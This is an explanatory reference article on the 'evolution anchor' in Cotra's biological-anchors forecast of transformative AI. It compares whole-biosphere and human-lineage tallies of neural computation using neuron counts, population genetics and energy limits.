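# Which animals count in the evolution anchor: the human lineage or the whole biosphere

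## What does the evolution anchor count?

The evolution anchor is the hypothesis that training a transformative AI system takes about as much computation as nervous systems performed over evolutionary history. A transformative system is one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra named the hypothesis in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) and estimated the computation at about 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations. She wrote the draft report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to estimate when training such a system might become affordable.

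A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a hundred seconds performs 10¹⁷ FLOP. The quantities in this subject differ so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

No one had trained a transformative AI system by 2020, so Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation training one would take. She started from the computation used by the process that produced human brains. The estimate depends on what one counts as that process. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in the roughly 32 years it takes a person to grow up, and the estimate for all of evolution since the first neurons is seventeen orders of magnitude larger. Cotra built six anchors from ideas like these. The lowest, which starts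 from a human lifetime, has a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP after she adjusts it upward, mainly because artificial networks need far more data than children do. The evolution anchor is the highest, and the other four have medians between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent and reserved another 10 percent for the possibility that all six are too low.

The evolution anchor is the highest of Cotra's six anchors, so people tend to read it as a soft ceiling. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, reason that if human engineers search at least as efficiently as natural selection did, they should not need more computation than it used. Cotra's forecast from all six anchors, centred on the 2050s, has aged badly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits her with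 foreseeing the AI boom but calls that date no longer plausible. The evolution anchor estimates past computation, though, so the wrong date does not settle whether she counted the right animals.

### Why add up brains at all

Evolutionary search is natural selection seen as a procedure that tries variants and keeps those that reproduce best. Programmers imitate it with genetic algorithms, which copy candidate programs with small random changes, score each copy with a fitness function, and breed the next generation from the high scorers. In nature, the fitness function is reproductive success in a particular environment, so an animal has to live its life to be scored.

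Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that scoring variants typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. A candidate brain has to develop, learn and act before anyone can score it, so a programmer who wanted to repeat evolution would have to run the nervous systems that evolution produced, including those that selection eliminated. A count of the ancestral line alone, meaning one unbroken chain of parent and offspring from an early animal to a living human, would therefore miss nearly all of this computation.

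Cotra has the same baseline in mind. Her hypothesis assumes that human-designed architectures and training algorithms save very little computation compared with simulating natural selection from a primitive start, such as a randomly connected nerve net of a few dozen cells.

Counting only organisms with nervous systems is itself a choice, which Shulman and Bostrom defend by arguing that engineers can skip much of what evolution had to invent. Computers run on electricity, so nobody needs to rediscover the molecules that power a cell, a discovery that may have taken a large share of all the selection that has occurred on Earth. This choice excludes the 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other prokaryotes alive today, which far outnumber the 10¹⁹ insects it includes. Cotra concedes that she may be leaving out something relevant, such as the evolution of the precursors of neurons, or the computation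 needed to simulate the DNA of early ancestors that had hardly any neurons.

The count could also include the environment in which the animals lived. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate two versions that need relatively little compute. Hardware that can run the video game *Minecraft*, kept going for a billion years, would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the hardware behind one simulation of the Earth's atmosphere about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹. A blogger they cite estimated 10⁶⁰ for simulating every atom. So the environment may dominate the total or barely affect it, depending on how much detail evolution needs. This uncertainty remains whichever animals one counts.

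### Cotra's calculation

The calculation multiplies the time since the first neurons by the amount of neural computation going on at a typical moment.

To estimate the time, Cotra dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from the other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), about 600 million years ago, because virtually all animals have neurons. She writes this as 10¹⁶ seconds. 600 million years is closer to 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and elsewhere she speaks of a billion years, which would be 3 × 10¹⁶, but a factor of two or three doesn't affect the argument.

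For the computation at a typical moment she starts with nematodes, a phylum of small worms. Estimates of the number alive today run from 10²⁰ to 10²², and she takes 10²¹. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), and she assumes 10⁴ FLOP/s per worm. All nematodes together then perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10²⁴, which is nearly the same. But the human population was vastly smaller for most of the past, while animals with tiny nervous systems were probably about as common as they are now. So she lets the worms stand for the whole period:

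10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ individuals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per individual = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The result is the centre of a wide distribution. Cotra put a spread of about five orders of magnitude on how much computation researchers would need relative to evolution, with a longer tail toward smaller amounts. She says she has spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of the others and that more research could easily improve the inputs. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, took about 10²³ FLOP, which by her accounting is less than one second of evolutionary history.

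### Animals or ancestors?

Cotra defines the hypothesis by the computation "performed in all animal brains over the course of evolution". One page later, in the calculation, she refers to ancestors instead. She infers that "the average ancestor across our entire evolutionary history was likely tiny", assigns it the FLOP/s of a nematode, and concludes that "our ancestors were collectively performing" 10²⁵ FLOP every second. She refers again to "the brains of all animals" on the next page. A few pages later she returns to "our ancestors", now at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which still gives 10⁴¹ FLOP over a full billion years.

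The number she uses, 10²¹, is an estimate of how many nematodes are alive today. These nematodes are not ancestors of humans, since their lineage split from the vertebrate lineage more than half a billion years ago. The estimate also covers an entire phylum with many thousands of species, whereas the ancestors of humans belonged, at any given time, to one species or to a few that were still interbreeding.

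The step from worms to ancestors does not follow either. Cotra has evidence that tiny animals do a large share of the neural computation in the biosphere and probably always have. This would show that our average ancestor was tiny only if "ancestor" meant "animal alive at the time". Human ancestors may well have been worm-like early on, but for most of the past half-billion years they were vertebrates, with far bigger brains than a nematode's and, almost certainly, far smaller populations.

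The calculation has two charitable readings. Cotra may be using "ancestor" loosely, for any animal in evolutionary history. Then 10⁴¹ is a count of the whole biosphere, and a low one, since it includes only nematodes (Cotra herself says that other animals with as few neurons are missing). Or she may mean actual ancestors, with nematodes as a stand-in for a population whose true size nobody knows. Both readings give 10⁴¹, but different corrections apply to each. Adding insects raises only the biosphere count, while evidence that ancestral populations were small lowers only the ancestor count, by a great deal.

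Later summaries repeat the ambiguity. An AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA defines the anchor as the number of animals that have ever lived times the computation each brain performed, then repeats that the "average ancestor" was like a nematode and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a sum over every organism with neurons, but list Cotra's inputs as the average ancestor and its average population. Neither summary mentions the difference between counting all animals and counting only ancestors. I suspect most readers take the anchor to cover the whole biosphere, because that definition comes first.

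### Counting neurons instead of worms

Shulman and Bostrom made their tally eight years before Cotra. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects and gave each 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. This is deliberately generous, since most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. The product is 10²⁴ neurons, which they raised tenfold, to 10²⁵, to cover copepods (small crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals.

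How much computation that represents depends on how finely one simulates a neuron. They estimated that simulating a billion years of such nervous systems in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. This is a rate (FLOP/s), while Cotra's 10⁴¹ is a total, so the two can't be compared directly. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a year's run at those rates comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

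The upper end agrees with their inputs. The lower end does not. Multiplying 10²⁵ neurons by a billion years and by the cost of each type of neuron model gives these totals:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Total over a billion years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Extremely simple single neuron | about 10³ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
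| Hodgkin–Huxley model (electrically realistic) | about 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Detailed model with many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁵⁰ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

The lowest-compute row corresponds to a rate of 10³⁴ FLOP/s for the one-year run, a thousand times the 10³¹ that Shulman and Bostrom printed. They give no reason for the lower figure. It would be correct for 10²² neurons, roughly the total for 10¹⁹ insects with about a thousand neurons each, but it may just be a slip. Their stated inputs give a range that starts at 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

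That is close to Cotra's total, partly by luck. She counted worms, while they counted mostly insects and did not mention worms. They also reach her figure only with the lowest estimate of compute per neuron. Cotra's own estimate for the human brain is about 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron, and at that rate the insect total would exceed 10⁴¹ by more than four orders of magnitude. That rate is surely too high for insects, because human neurons have unusually many synapses. Still, it suggests that 10⁴¹ may be well short of the computation all animals performed.

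Shulman and Bostrom's wording has the same problem as Cotra's. They count the world's insects but describe the result as the neural computations "performed in our evolutionary past". They use their one figure for humans alone, fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons before agriculture, only as a contrast to their total, which is seven orders of magnitude larger. They also list ways an engineer could search with less computation than nature, which might reduce the total by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The list includes better-aimed fitness functions and fewer lethal mutations, but not leaving out the insects.

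### Totals from the Earth's energy supply

Another approach uses energy instead of counting animals. Computation takes energy, and the Earth receives a known amount of it, which limits how much computation can have happened here. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* uses this argument to bound Cotra's most conservative anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt lay out the steps, which they credit to Ege Erdil.

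Erdil starts from an energy budget of 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules at the temperature of outer space. Dividing the budget by this minimum gives some 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a year. He then takes off two to three orders of magnitude because one FLOP needs many erasures, and four to five because real physical systems use far more than the minimum energy. He takes off another two to three because most of the energy never goes into evolution, and two more because the Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer than space. That leaves about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

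Ahuja and Schmidt thought the Landauer limit was too generous and replaced it with the efficiency of actual biology. If energy turns into computation at the rate of a human brain, the ceiling is 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. At the rate of a whole human body, which also uses energy for muscles and a gut, it is about 2 × 10⁴⁰. Both ceilings are slightly below the 10⁴¹ FLOP they are supposed to cap, but the inputs are so rough that this is not a serious problem. The ceilings are much further below the estimates from Shulman and Bostrom's more computationally demanding neuron models, but those models count the operations needed to simulate a neuron on a computer, which can be far more than the neuron itself performs.

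These totals do not help in choosing between counting only human ancestors and counting all animals. Sunlight falls on the whole planet, so an energy budget based on it covers every lineage and cannot show what share of the computation took place in any one of them.

### Where the line could go

The dispute is over whether to count off-lineage animals, those that lived after their branch split from the one that led to humans. A whole-biosphere tally counts every animal that had neurons, including these. A lineage-only tally counts only ancestral populations, which at any given time consist of all members of the species from which humans descend, even those that left no descendants.

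Part of the disagreement comes from two questions that are easy to confuse. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish what it actually took evolution to produce human-level intelligence from what it would take people to reproduce the result by evolutionary means with modern technology. The whole biosphere may seem the natural answer to the first question, since all of it was there. Answering the second requires working out which animals a rerun could do without. Neither question alone settles which animals count, because even the historical one is about what it *took*, and a worm in the seabed may have had nothing to do with it.

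One position is to count everything, on the view that evolution was a single search across all lineages and that ours is the one that happened to succeed. Another is to count only the lineage, on the view that a beetle's nervous system was solving a beetle's problems and contributed nothing to the human brain. In between, one can count other animals at a discount. If L is the lineage-only tally, B the whole-biosphere tally and d a number between 0 and 1, the total is

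L + d × (B − L)

with d = 0 for the lineage alone and d = 1 for everything. When B is much larger than L, even a small d matters: counting other animals at one percent takes only two orders of magnitude off B, and the result can still be far above L. So a defender of the lineage-only tally has to argue that other animals contributed almost nothing, and how close to nothing depends on how far apart B and L are.

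## How much smaller is the total if only the human lineage counts?

The lineage-only tally L is three to ten orders of magnitude smaller than the whole-biosphere tally B, and probably six to eight. The range is wide because nobody knows how many members the ancestral species had, or how much computation a neuron in a small animal performs. There appears to be no published total for the lineage alone. Shulman and Bostrom mention the population sizes "available to human evolution" as one way to gauge the power of evolutionary search, but the figure they cite, Baum's very rough 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures, covers every creature that has ever existed on Earth. Anyone who wants a lineage-only total has to build it from population genetics, ecology and Cotra's figures for individual brains.

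### Four boundaries

"The human lineage" could mean four different sets of animals.

The smallest version of the human lineage is a single line of ancestors: a living woman, her mother, her grandmother and so on, back to the first animals with neurons. If each ancestor counts from her birth until the birth of the next in line, the total includes only one brain at any moment.

A much larger set contains every individual that has living descendants. The number of places in a person's family tree doubles with each generation back, from two parents to four grandparents to more than eight million places 23 generations ago. A population of a million can't fill those places with different people, so the same individuals appear many times. Not much further back, almost everyone with any living descendants is an ancestor of everyone alive.

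How many leave no surviving descendants? Suppose a stable population in which each adult has two children who reach adulthood on average, with the number varying at random (a Poisson distribution). The chance q that an adult's descendants eventually die out then satisfies

q = e^(−2(1 − q))

which gives q ≈ 0.2. Four adults in five would be ancestors of later generations.

The ancestral population adds the remaining fifth, along with all the young that died before breeding. An even wider count could include relatives that had begun to split off but still interbred with the ancestors.

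Selection works by comparing animals, so a count of only the successful ancestors leaves out part of the process. It also relies on hindsight, because a programmer rerunning evolution could not know which animals would become ancestors without simulating the others too. The narrowest count that still describes a search therefore covers the whole ancestral population, including the animals that left no surviving descendants.

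Leaving out the losers would affect some periods far more than others. In humans it would remove about a fifth of adults. But many marine animals release vast numbers of eggs, and almost all the larvae die. Buffalo (2021), in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, gives the example of the Pacific oyster, in which so few adults parent the next generation that the population behaves genetically as if it were a million times smaller. Our early marine ancestors may have bred similarly. Still, a larva that dies within days has done very little computing, so the losers' share of the computation is smaller than their share of the births.

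### How off-lineage animals accumulate

If neurons evolved once, a single ancestral species had them at first, so no animals were off-lineage and L and B were equal. When that species split in two, one branch led to humans and everything on the other was off-lineage. Each later split in the human lineage added another off-lineage branch.

Animals on the human lineage before a split count in full, even if other species also descend from them. An ape that lived eight million years ago may be an ancestor of both humans and chimpanzees, and it counts. Its descendants on the chimpanzee side stop counting only after the two populations separate. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates that separation to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, the gorilla split to 10.6–10.9 million and the orangutan split to 18.2–19.6 million. *Divergence, demography and gene loss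 along the human lineage* (Kim, Igawa and colleagues, 2010) puts the split from Old World monkeys at roughly 30 million years ago and the split from New World monkeys at 45 million. On the dated family tree that Buffalo uses, vertebrates split from sea squirts and their relatives about 570 million years ago. Insects and nematodes had already split off by then, so almost all the animals in Cotra's count and in Shulman and Bostrom's have been outside the human lineage for nearly the whole period.

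The human lineage includes only about one species at any given time, while the rest of the animal kingdom keeps branching. The LessWrong text *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* gives the example of the Permian period, which ended about 250 million years ago. Hundreds of thousands of animal species were alive then, but only one, a small burrowing animal among many similar ones, was the ancestor of all mammals.

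As a crude first estimate, if every species performed the same amount of computation, B would exceed L by a factor equal to the number of species. That number was in the hundreds of thousands in the Permian and is about 1.5 million today across the six animal phyla that Buffalo tabulates. So the gap would be five or six orders of magnitude.

Species may differ less in total computation than in population size. Small animals live at higher densities than large ones largely because each needs less food, so a common mouse species and a rare ape species may use similar amounts of energy per square kilometre. Energy is only a loose guide to computation, since animals use very different shares of it on their brains. Human ancestors came to use an unusually large share, so the gap between their total and the whole biosphere's should be smaller than the number of species implies. A better estimate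 would need actual population sizes.

### Census size and effective size

Biologists measure population size in two ways. Census size is the number of individuals alive. Effective size, written Nₑ, is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety to chance as fast as the real one does. In the idealised population, every individual has the same chance of parenting the next generation.

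The total should be calculated from the census size, because every living animal's brain computes whether or not the animal breeds. The effective size determines how quickly chance changes the gene pool, and it can be tiny even in a population with billions of working brains. Nobody can count the animals that were alive millions of years ago, but their effective size has left traces in living genomes.

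These traces exist because mutation keeps adding differences between gene copies while chance keeps removing them, and chance works faster in small populations. When the two balance, the share of DNA letters at which two copies differ is approximately

π = 4Nₑμ

where μ is the mutation rate per letter per generation. Kim and colleagues put this share at about 0.4 percent in the ancestors of today's apes. With one mutation per billion letters per year and a generation of ten years, μ is 10⁻⁸, and Nₑ comes to 0.004 / (4 × 10⁻⁸) = 100,000. Living people have about a fifth of that variety and generations twice as long, which gives an effective size of about 10,000.

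Surveys across species find that effective size averages roughly a tenth of census size, as Buffalo reports, so a simple way to estimate census size is to multiply effective size by ten. That multiplier may be too low for long periods. The surveys measure effective size over a few generations, while genomes reflect it over hundreds of thousands of years, where a few small generations lower it disproportionately. Suppose a population has a million members for nine generations and 10,000 in the tenth. The total computation depends on the ordinary average, which is about 900,000, but the long-term effective size is close to the harmonic mean, which is only about 92,000.

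The rule fails for very abundant animals. Across the 172 kinds of animal in Buffalo's sample, estimated census sizes span 12 orders of magnitude, while genetic diversity spans only three. Biologists call this mismatch Lewontin's paradox. It means that a population size estimated from the genome may not be much larger for a species with 10¹² members than for one with 10⁷. Buffalo calculated how much diversity natural selection removes from nearby stretches of DNA and found that even strong selection removes too little to explain the paradox.

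Buffalo estimated census sizes from ecology instead. He fitted a relationship between body size and population density to data on 696 kinds of animal, used it to predict each species' density, and multiplied by the area in which people have recorded the species. The results are rough. His estimate for the Eurasian lynx is about a hundred times too high, because people have reduced its density and broken up its range. His estimate for humans is too low, because the method predicts the density of a wild mammal of our size and doesn't account for farming. That makes the human estimate more useful here, because our ancestors were wild mammals for nearly all of the past two million years. In his estimates, humans fall among the species with 10⁴ to 10⁷ members, and the most abundant species in the sample exceed 10¹².

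### What genomes reveal about ancestral primates

The evidence is better for primates, because geneticists can estimate effective sizes at particular points in the past by comparing the family trees of different stretches of the genome. Chimpanzees are our closest relatives, yet about 15 percent of the human genome is closer to the gorilla's, and in another 15 percent the chimpanzee and the gorilla are closest to each other. This mismatch, called incomplete lineage sorting, occurs when a species splits twice in quick succession. Old gene variants survive the first split, and the new species then inherit them in a pattern that doesn't match the order of the splits. Variants survive longer in larger populations, so the amount of mismatch gives an estimate of the ancestral effective size.

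In *Pervasive incomplete lineage sorting illuminates speciation and selection in primates*, Rivas-González, Rousselle and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 50 primate genomes and found substantial mismatch on 29 ancestral branches, affecting up to 64 percent of the genome. The populations they reconstructed get larger further back in time, with effective sizes from tens of thousands to about 2.3 million. With more complete ape genomes, Yoo and colleagues estimated 198,000 for the common ancestors of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, and 132,000 for the older population that also gave rise to gorillas. Here the older population is smaller, contrary to the general trend, but the difference hardly matters for a tally in orders of magnitude. Both estimates are within a factor of two of the 100,000 that Kim and colleagues had obtained 15 years earlier from 83 short stretches of DNA.

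Interbreeding complicates these estimates and affects the widest of the four boundaries. If two species hybridised after they split, one of the two mismatched family trees should be more common than the other, and the stretches of DNA supporting it should be longer and more similar. Rivas-González and colleagues found the two trees about equally common on most branches, with exceptions among macaques and gibbons. But the test can't detect hybridisation with a species that later died out without descendants, and most species die out. Genes from such a species would make the ancestral population look larger, so the effective sizes may already include some interbreeding relatives.

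The population of the human lineage seems to have shrunk after the split from chimpanzees. Kim and colleagues collected data on 31 stretches of DNA on ordinary (non-sex) chromosomes from people around the world and estimated when all the variants of each stretch last shared an ancestor. For six stretches (19 percent), it was more than two million years ago. This would be very unlikely with a constant effective population size of 10,000, which predicts that only 2 percent of stretches would be that old. A constant size of 100,000 predicts 99.6 percent. A sudden tenfold drop about a million years ago fits the observed 19 percent. The date is uncertain because all six stretches came from earlier publications and none from the 19 that the team had chosen at random. Kim and colleagues suspect that researchers had preferred to publish unusually variable stretches. The evidence for the smaller size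 is firmer, since two different measures of genetic variety in living people both give about 15,000.

### The last two million years

These figures are enough to work out the most recent stage, the two million years in which our ancestors belonged to the genus *Homo*. Two million years is 6.3 × 10¹³ seconds. At Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain, one ancestral line performs

6.3 × 10¹³ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP

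This equals the computation of 100,000 human childhoods of twenty years each. It slightly overstates the true figure because early *Homo* had a smaller brain than we do.

For the ancestral population, one multiplies by the number of people alive at a time. An effective size of 10,000 and the factor of ten suggest 10⁵. At the top end, Shulman and Bostrom put the population before agriculture below 10⁷. The total is then

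- 6 × 10³³ FLOP for a population of 10⁵
- 6 × 10³⁵ FLOP for a population of 10⁷

Counting the whole ancestral population instead of a single line of descent adds five to seven orders of magnitude to the total. Counting only adults with surviving descendants would lower the population totals by about a fifth, and adding two related populations that interbred with the ancestral one, each as large as it, would triple them. Both changes are small compared with the hundredfold uncertainty about the ancestral population's size.

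### Adding the earlier stages

The earlier stages lasted 300 times as long, and their populations are harder to estimate. The table below is this reference's own arithmetic, not a published result, and most of its inputs are guesses consistent with the sources. It starts 600 million years ago, as Cotra's calculation does. "Population" means the census size of one species, averaged over the stage.

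| Stage | Duration (million years) | Population, low to high | FLOP/s per brain, low to high | Total FLOP, low case | Total FLOP, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early worm-like animals | 100 | 10⁹ to 10¹³ | 10⁴ to 10⁷ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10³⁵ |
| Fish and early land vertebrates | 275 | 10⁷ to 10¹¹ | 10⁹ to 10¹¹ | 9 × 10³¹ | 9 × 10³⁷ |
| Early mammals | 160 | 10⁶ to 10⁹ | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 5 × 10³² | 5 × 10³⁶ |
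| Primates, up to the first *Homo* | 63 | 10⁶ to 2 × 10⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10³⁶ |
| Hominins of the genus *Homo* | 2 | 10⁵ to 10⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10³³ | 6 × 10³⁵ |
| Whole lineage | 600 | | | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10³⁸ |

The primate populations are ten times the effective sizes from genetics: 100,000 in the low case, and in the high case the largest value that Rivas-González and colleagues report anywhere on the primate tree. The early mammal populations are calculated with Buffalo's method of multiplying density by range. A mouse-sized animal has a population of a million if it lives at 100 per square kilometre over 10,000 square kilometres, and a billion if it lives at 1,000 per square kilometre over a million square kilometres. For worms and fish, there is little evidence beyond Buffalo's most abundant species and his finding that chordates, the phylum that includes vertebrates, tend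 to have smaller populations than other animals.

The brain figures use rounded neuron counts of a thousand for a worm-like ancestor, ten million for a fish, a hundred million for an early mammal, and one to ten billion for a primate. The high case assumes that each neuron performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s, as in humans. The low case uses Cotra's nematode figure for the whole brain of worm-like ancestors, and assumes 100 FLOP/s per neuron for fish, 1,000 for early mammals, and the same 10⁴ for primates. The rates are lower for simpler animals because neurons in simple nervous systems tend to have fewer synapses.

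The stage that contributes most to the total differs between the low and high cases. In the low case, primates contribute about three quarters of the total and *Homo* nearly all the rest, although *Homo* accounts for only a three-hundredth of the time. In the high case, fish and early land vertebrates contribute about 90 percent and *Homo* less than one percent.

The cases differ this much because only the high case has enough small-brained ancestors to make up for their small brains. In the high case, the whole population performs between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP/s in every stage, so the longest stage contributes the most to the total. In the low case, the rate climbs from 10¹³ FLOP/s among the worms to 10²⁰ in *Homo*, so the latest stages contribute the most.

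Changing the assumed number of ancestral fish can change which animals contribute most to the total. With 10⁹ fish in the high case instead of 10¹¹, the total falls to 10³⁷ and early mammals become the largest contributors. With 10¹¹ fish in the low case instead of 10⁷, the total rises thirtyfold and fish contribute the most there too. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how common one unknown series of fish and early land vertebrates was over 275 million years. An average over that long depends mostly on the times when the ancestral species was abundant, which is a reason not to dismiss the high case.

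The worm-like ancestors contribute less than one percent in either case. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode. That may well be true of the average individual in the lineage, since the early populations were probably the largest, but most of the computation happened in vertebrates.

The low total is unlikely to be a large overestimate. If Cotra's rate for the human brain is right and *Homo* averaged at least 10⁵ members, the last two million years alone account for at least 6 × 10³³ FLOP. There is no similar limit on how far the true total could exceed the high one, because a few extremely abundant ancestral species could raise it.

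### How far apart are the two tallies?

The answer depends heavily on the unit, even for a single moment. A generous estimate for the human population just before agriculture is 10⁷. Cotra's 10²¹ nematodes outnumber those people by fourteen orders of magnitude. In neurons, the gap is seven orders by Shulman and Bostrom's figures. In FLOP/s, it is only three, because Cotra's values per brain give 10²² for humans and 10²⁵ for nematodes.

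The last two comparisons differ by a factor of ten thousand, for two reasons. First, they count different animals. A *C. elegans* worm has 302 neurons, so 10²¹ worms have 3 × 10²³, about thirty times fewer than the 10²⁵ in Shulman and Bostrom's count of insects, copepods and vertebrates. Second, neurons don't all perform the same amount of computation. Cotra's 10⁴ FLOP/s for a worm is about 33 per neuron, while her figure for humans is 10⁴ per neuron, 300 times as much. Multiplying thirty by 300 gives roughly ten thousand.

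FLOP is a better unit than neurons here because the anchor is a claim about computation, and a neuron count treats a neuron with twenty-odd connections as equal to one with thousands. But leaving out insects is hard to justify in a count of the whole biosphere. In the global figures Buffalo uses to check his estimates, arthropods, the phylum that includes insects, make up 46 percent of the biomass of six major animal phyla, while nematodes make up less than one percent. A fair comparison would keep Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons and use a rate of computation per neuron that suits a small animal.

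The next table, also calculated for this report, does this over 600 million years, assuming that neurons were as plentiful throughout as they are now. It gives the gap in orders of magnitude.

| Whole-biosphere tally | B (FLOP) | Gap if L = 10³⁸ | Gap if L = 3 × 10³⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's nematodes | 10⁴¹ | 3 | 6.5 |
| 10²⁵ neurons at the worm's 33 FLOP/s | 6 × 10⁴² | 5 | 8 |
| 10²⁵ neurons at 1,000 FLOP/s | 2 × 10⁴⁴ | 6 | 10 |

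The gap of three orders of magnitude requires leaving out every animal except nematodes and assuming that the ancestors had large populations, with the human rate for all their neurons. The gap of ten requires small ancestral populations throughout. If insects are included and L is about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, halfway between its low and high cases on a logarithmic scale, the gap is between six and a half and eight orders of magnitude. That is somewhat more than the five or six estimated from the number of species, a method that shares few assumptions with this one.

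These ratios also determine how steeply other animals must be discounted before they stop mattering to the total. In the formula L + d × (B − L), off-lineage animals contribute as much as the lineage when d is about L/B, which is a tenth of a percent if the gap is three orders of magnitude and one part in ten million if it is seven. With the larger gap, even if off-lineage computation counted only a millionth as much as an ancestor's, it would still make up about nine tenths of the total.

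## Were other animals selected for anything like intelligence?

Natural selection favoured flexible cognition in some animals outside the human lineage, such as crows and octopuses, and probably did little to favour it in most others. But selection didn't favour cognition throughout the human lineage either. For most of the past 600 million years, whether our ancestors bred depended on how well they swam, hid, fed and resisted disease. So even if selection did little to favour cognition in most other animals, that isn't a good reason to count only human ancestors.

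Counting just the human lineage is a good approximation only if other animals deserve almost no weight, perhaps less than one part in ten million. The usual reason for giving them so little weight is that their nervous systems evolved for purposes unrelated to human intelligence.

### The argument from unrelated goals

An engineer who wanted to evolve an intelligent system would select for intelligence, whereas natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring. Shulman and Bostrom argue that only a small portion of all the selection on Earth has been for intelligence, partly because intelligence has drawbacks. A better brain may use more energy and take longer to mature. When these drawbacks outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour, selection may favour less intelligent animals.

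Dangerous environments make this worse, because an animal that dies young has little time to use what it learns. Suppose an animal spends t days learning a skill that then adds b to its breeding success on each remaining day of its life. If it lives T days and the extra brain tissue costs it c in breeding success, the tissue is worth having only when

b(T − t) > c

If learning takes 20 days, an animal that lives 30 days has 10 days to benefit from it. An animal that lives 3,000 days has 2,980, so it benefits about 300 times as much from the same brain.

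Weak selection also makes evolution slow. In a standard approximation from population genetics, a new mutation that gives its carriers a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of escaping early loss by chance. If it escapes, it takes roughly 2 ln(2N)/s generations to spread through a population of N animals. In a population of a million, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has a 2 percent chance of escaping early loss and then takes about 2,900 generations to spread. With a 0.1 percent advantage, those figures become 0.2 percent and about 29,000 generations. Shulman and Bostrom add that later improvements often depend on earlier ones, so a delay to one innovation also delays selection for the next.

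Much selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence. Parasites evolve ways around their hosts' immune systems and the hosts evolve new defences, often with no lasting gain for either. Biologists call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Populations can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a very different design would be better.

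On this argument, an estimate of the computation it took to evolve human intelligence shouldn't include a beetle's computation, just as the cost of developing a vaccine doesn't include a shampoo factory's budget.

But Shulman and Bostrom raise these points to show where an engineer could save computation, for instance by giving candidates a smooth series of increasingly difficult tests, or an environment that rewards abstract reasoning more than fast reflexes. These savings apply to all of evolution, including the human lineage. If selection acted on cognition to the same small extent everywhere, the savings would shrink the lineage-only tally L and the whole-biosphere tally B by the same factor, and the ratio between them would stay the same. Leaving out other animals is justified only if selection on cognition was far stronger in human ancestors than elsewhere.

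### Our ancestors had other goals too

Suppose we count only the computation that took place while selection mainly favoured intelligence. In the high estimate for the human lineage, fish and early land vertebrates perform about 90 percent of the computation. Excluding them because selection mostly favoured good swimming and crawling lowers that estimate from 10³⁸ to 10³⁷ FLOP. Excluding the early mammals and the tree-climbing primates as well leaves only the genus *Homo*, with 6 × 10³³ to 6 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Together, these exclusions remove about three quarters of the lineage's computation in the low estimate and more than 99 percent in the high one.

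Even this remainder is too large, since early humans also had to survive infections and childbirth. Counting only selection for intelligence would therefore include only part of the lineage-only tally, plus something for any other animals in which selection favoured intelligence.

A defender of the lineage-only tally can reply that later abilities grew out of traits that evolved for other purposes, a change of use that biologists call exaptation. Primate hands that could grip branches could later grip tools, and the brain that helped a fish steer towards its prey was the starting point for every later vertebrate brain. On this view, the computation of ancestral fish counts because we inherited what their evolution produced, whatever its original use.

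Genetic evidence supports the claim that much of the human brain's equipment is old. *Comparative genomics of human brain and immune gene preservation across species* (2026) reports that a larger share of human brain genes than of immune or control genes is found in non-primate species, and that fewer brain genes are missing from whole branches of the primate family tree. The brain genes therefore probably originated before primates did. Some useful genes are much older. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies differ widely in anatomy but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, inherited from the animals' common ancestor.

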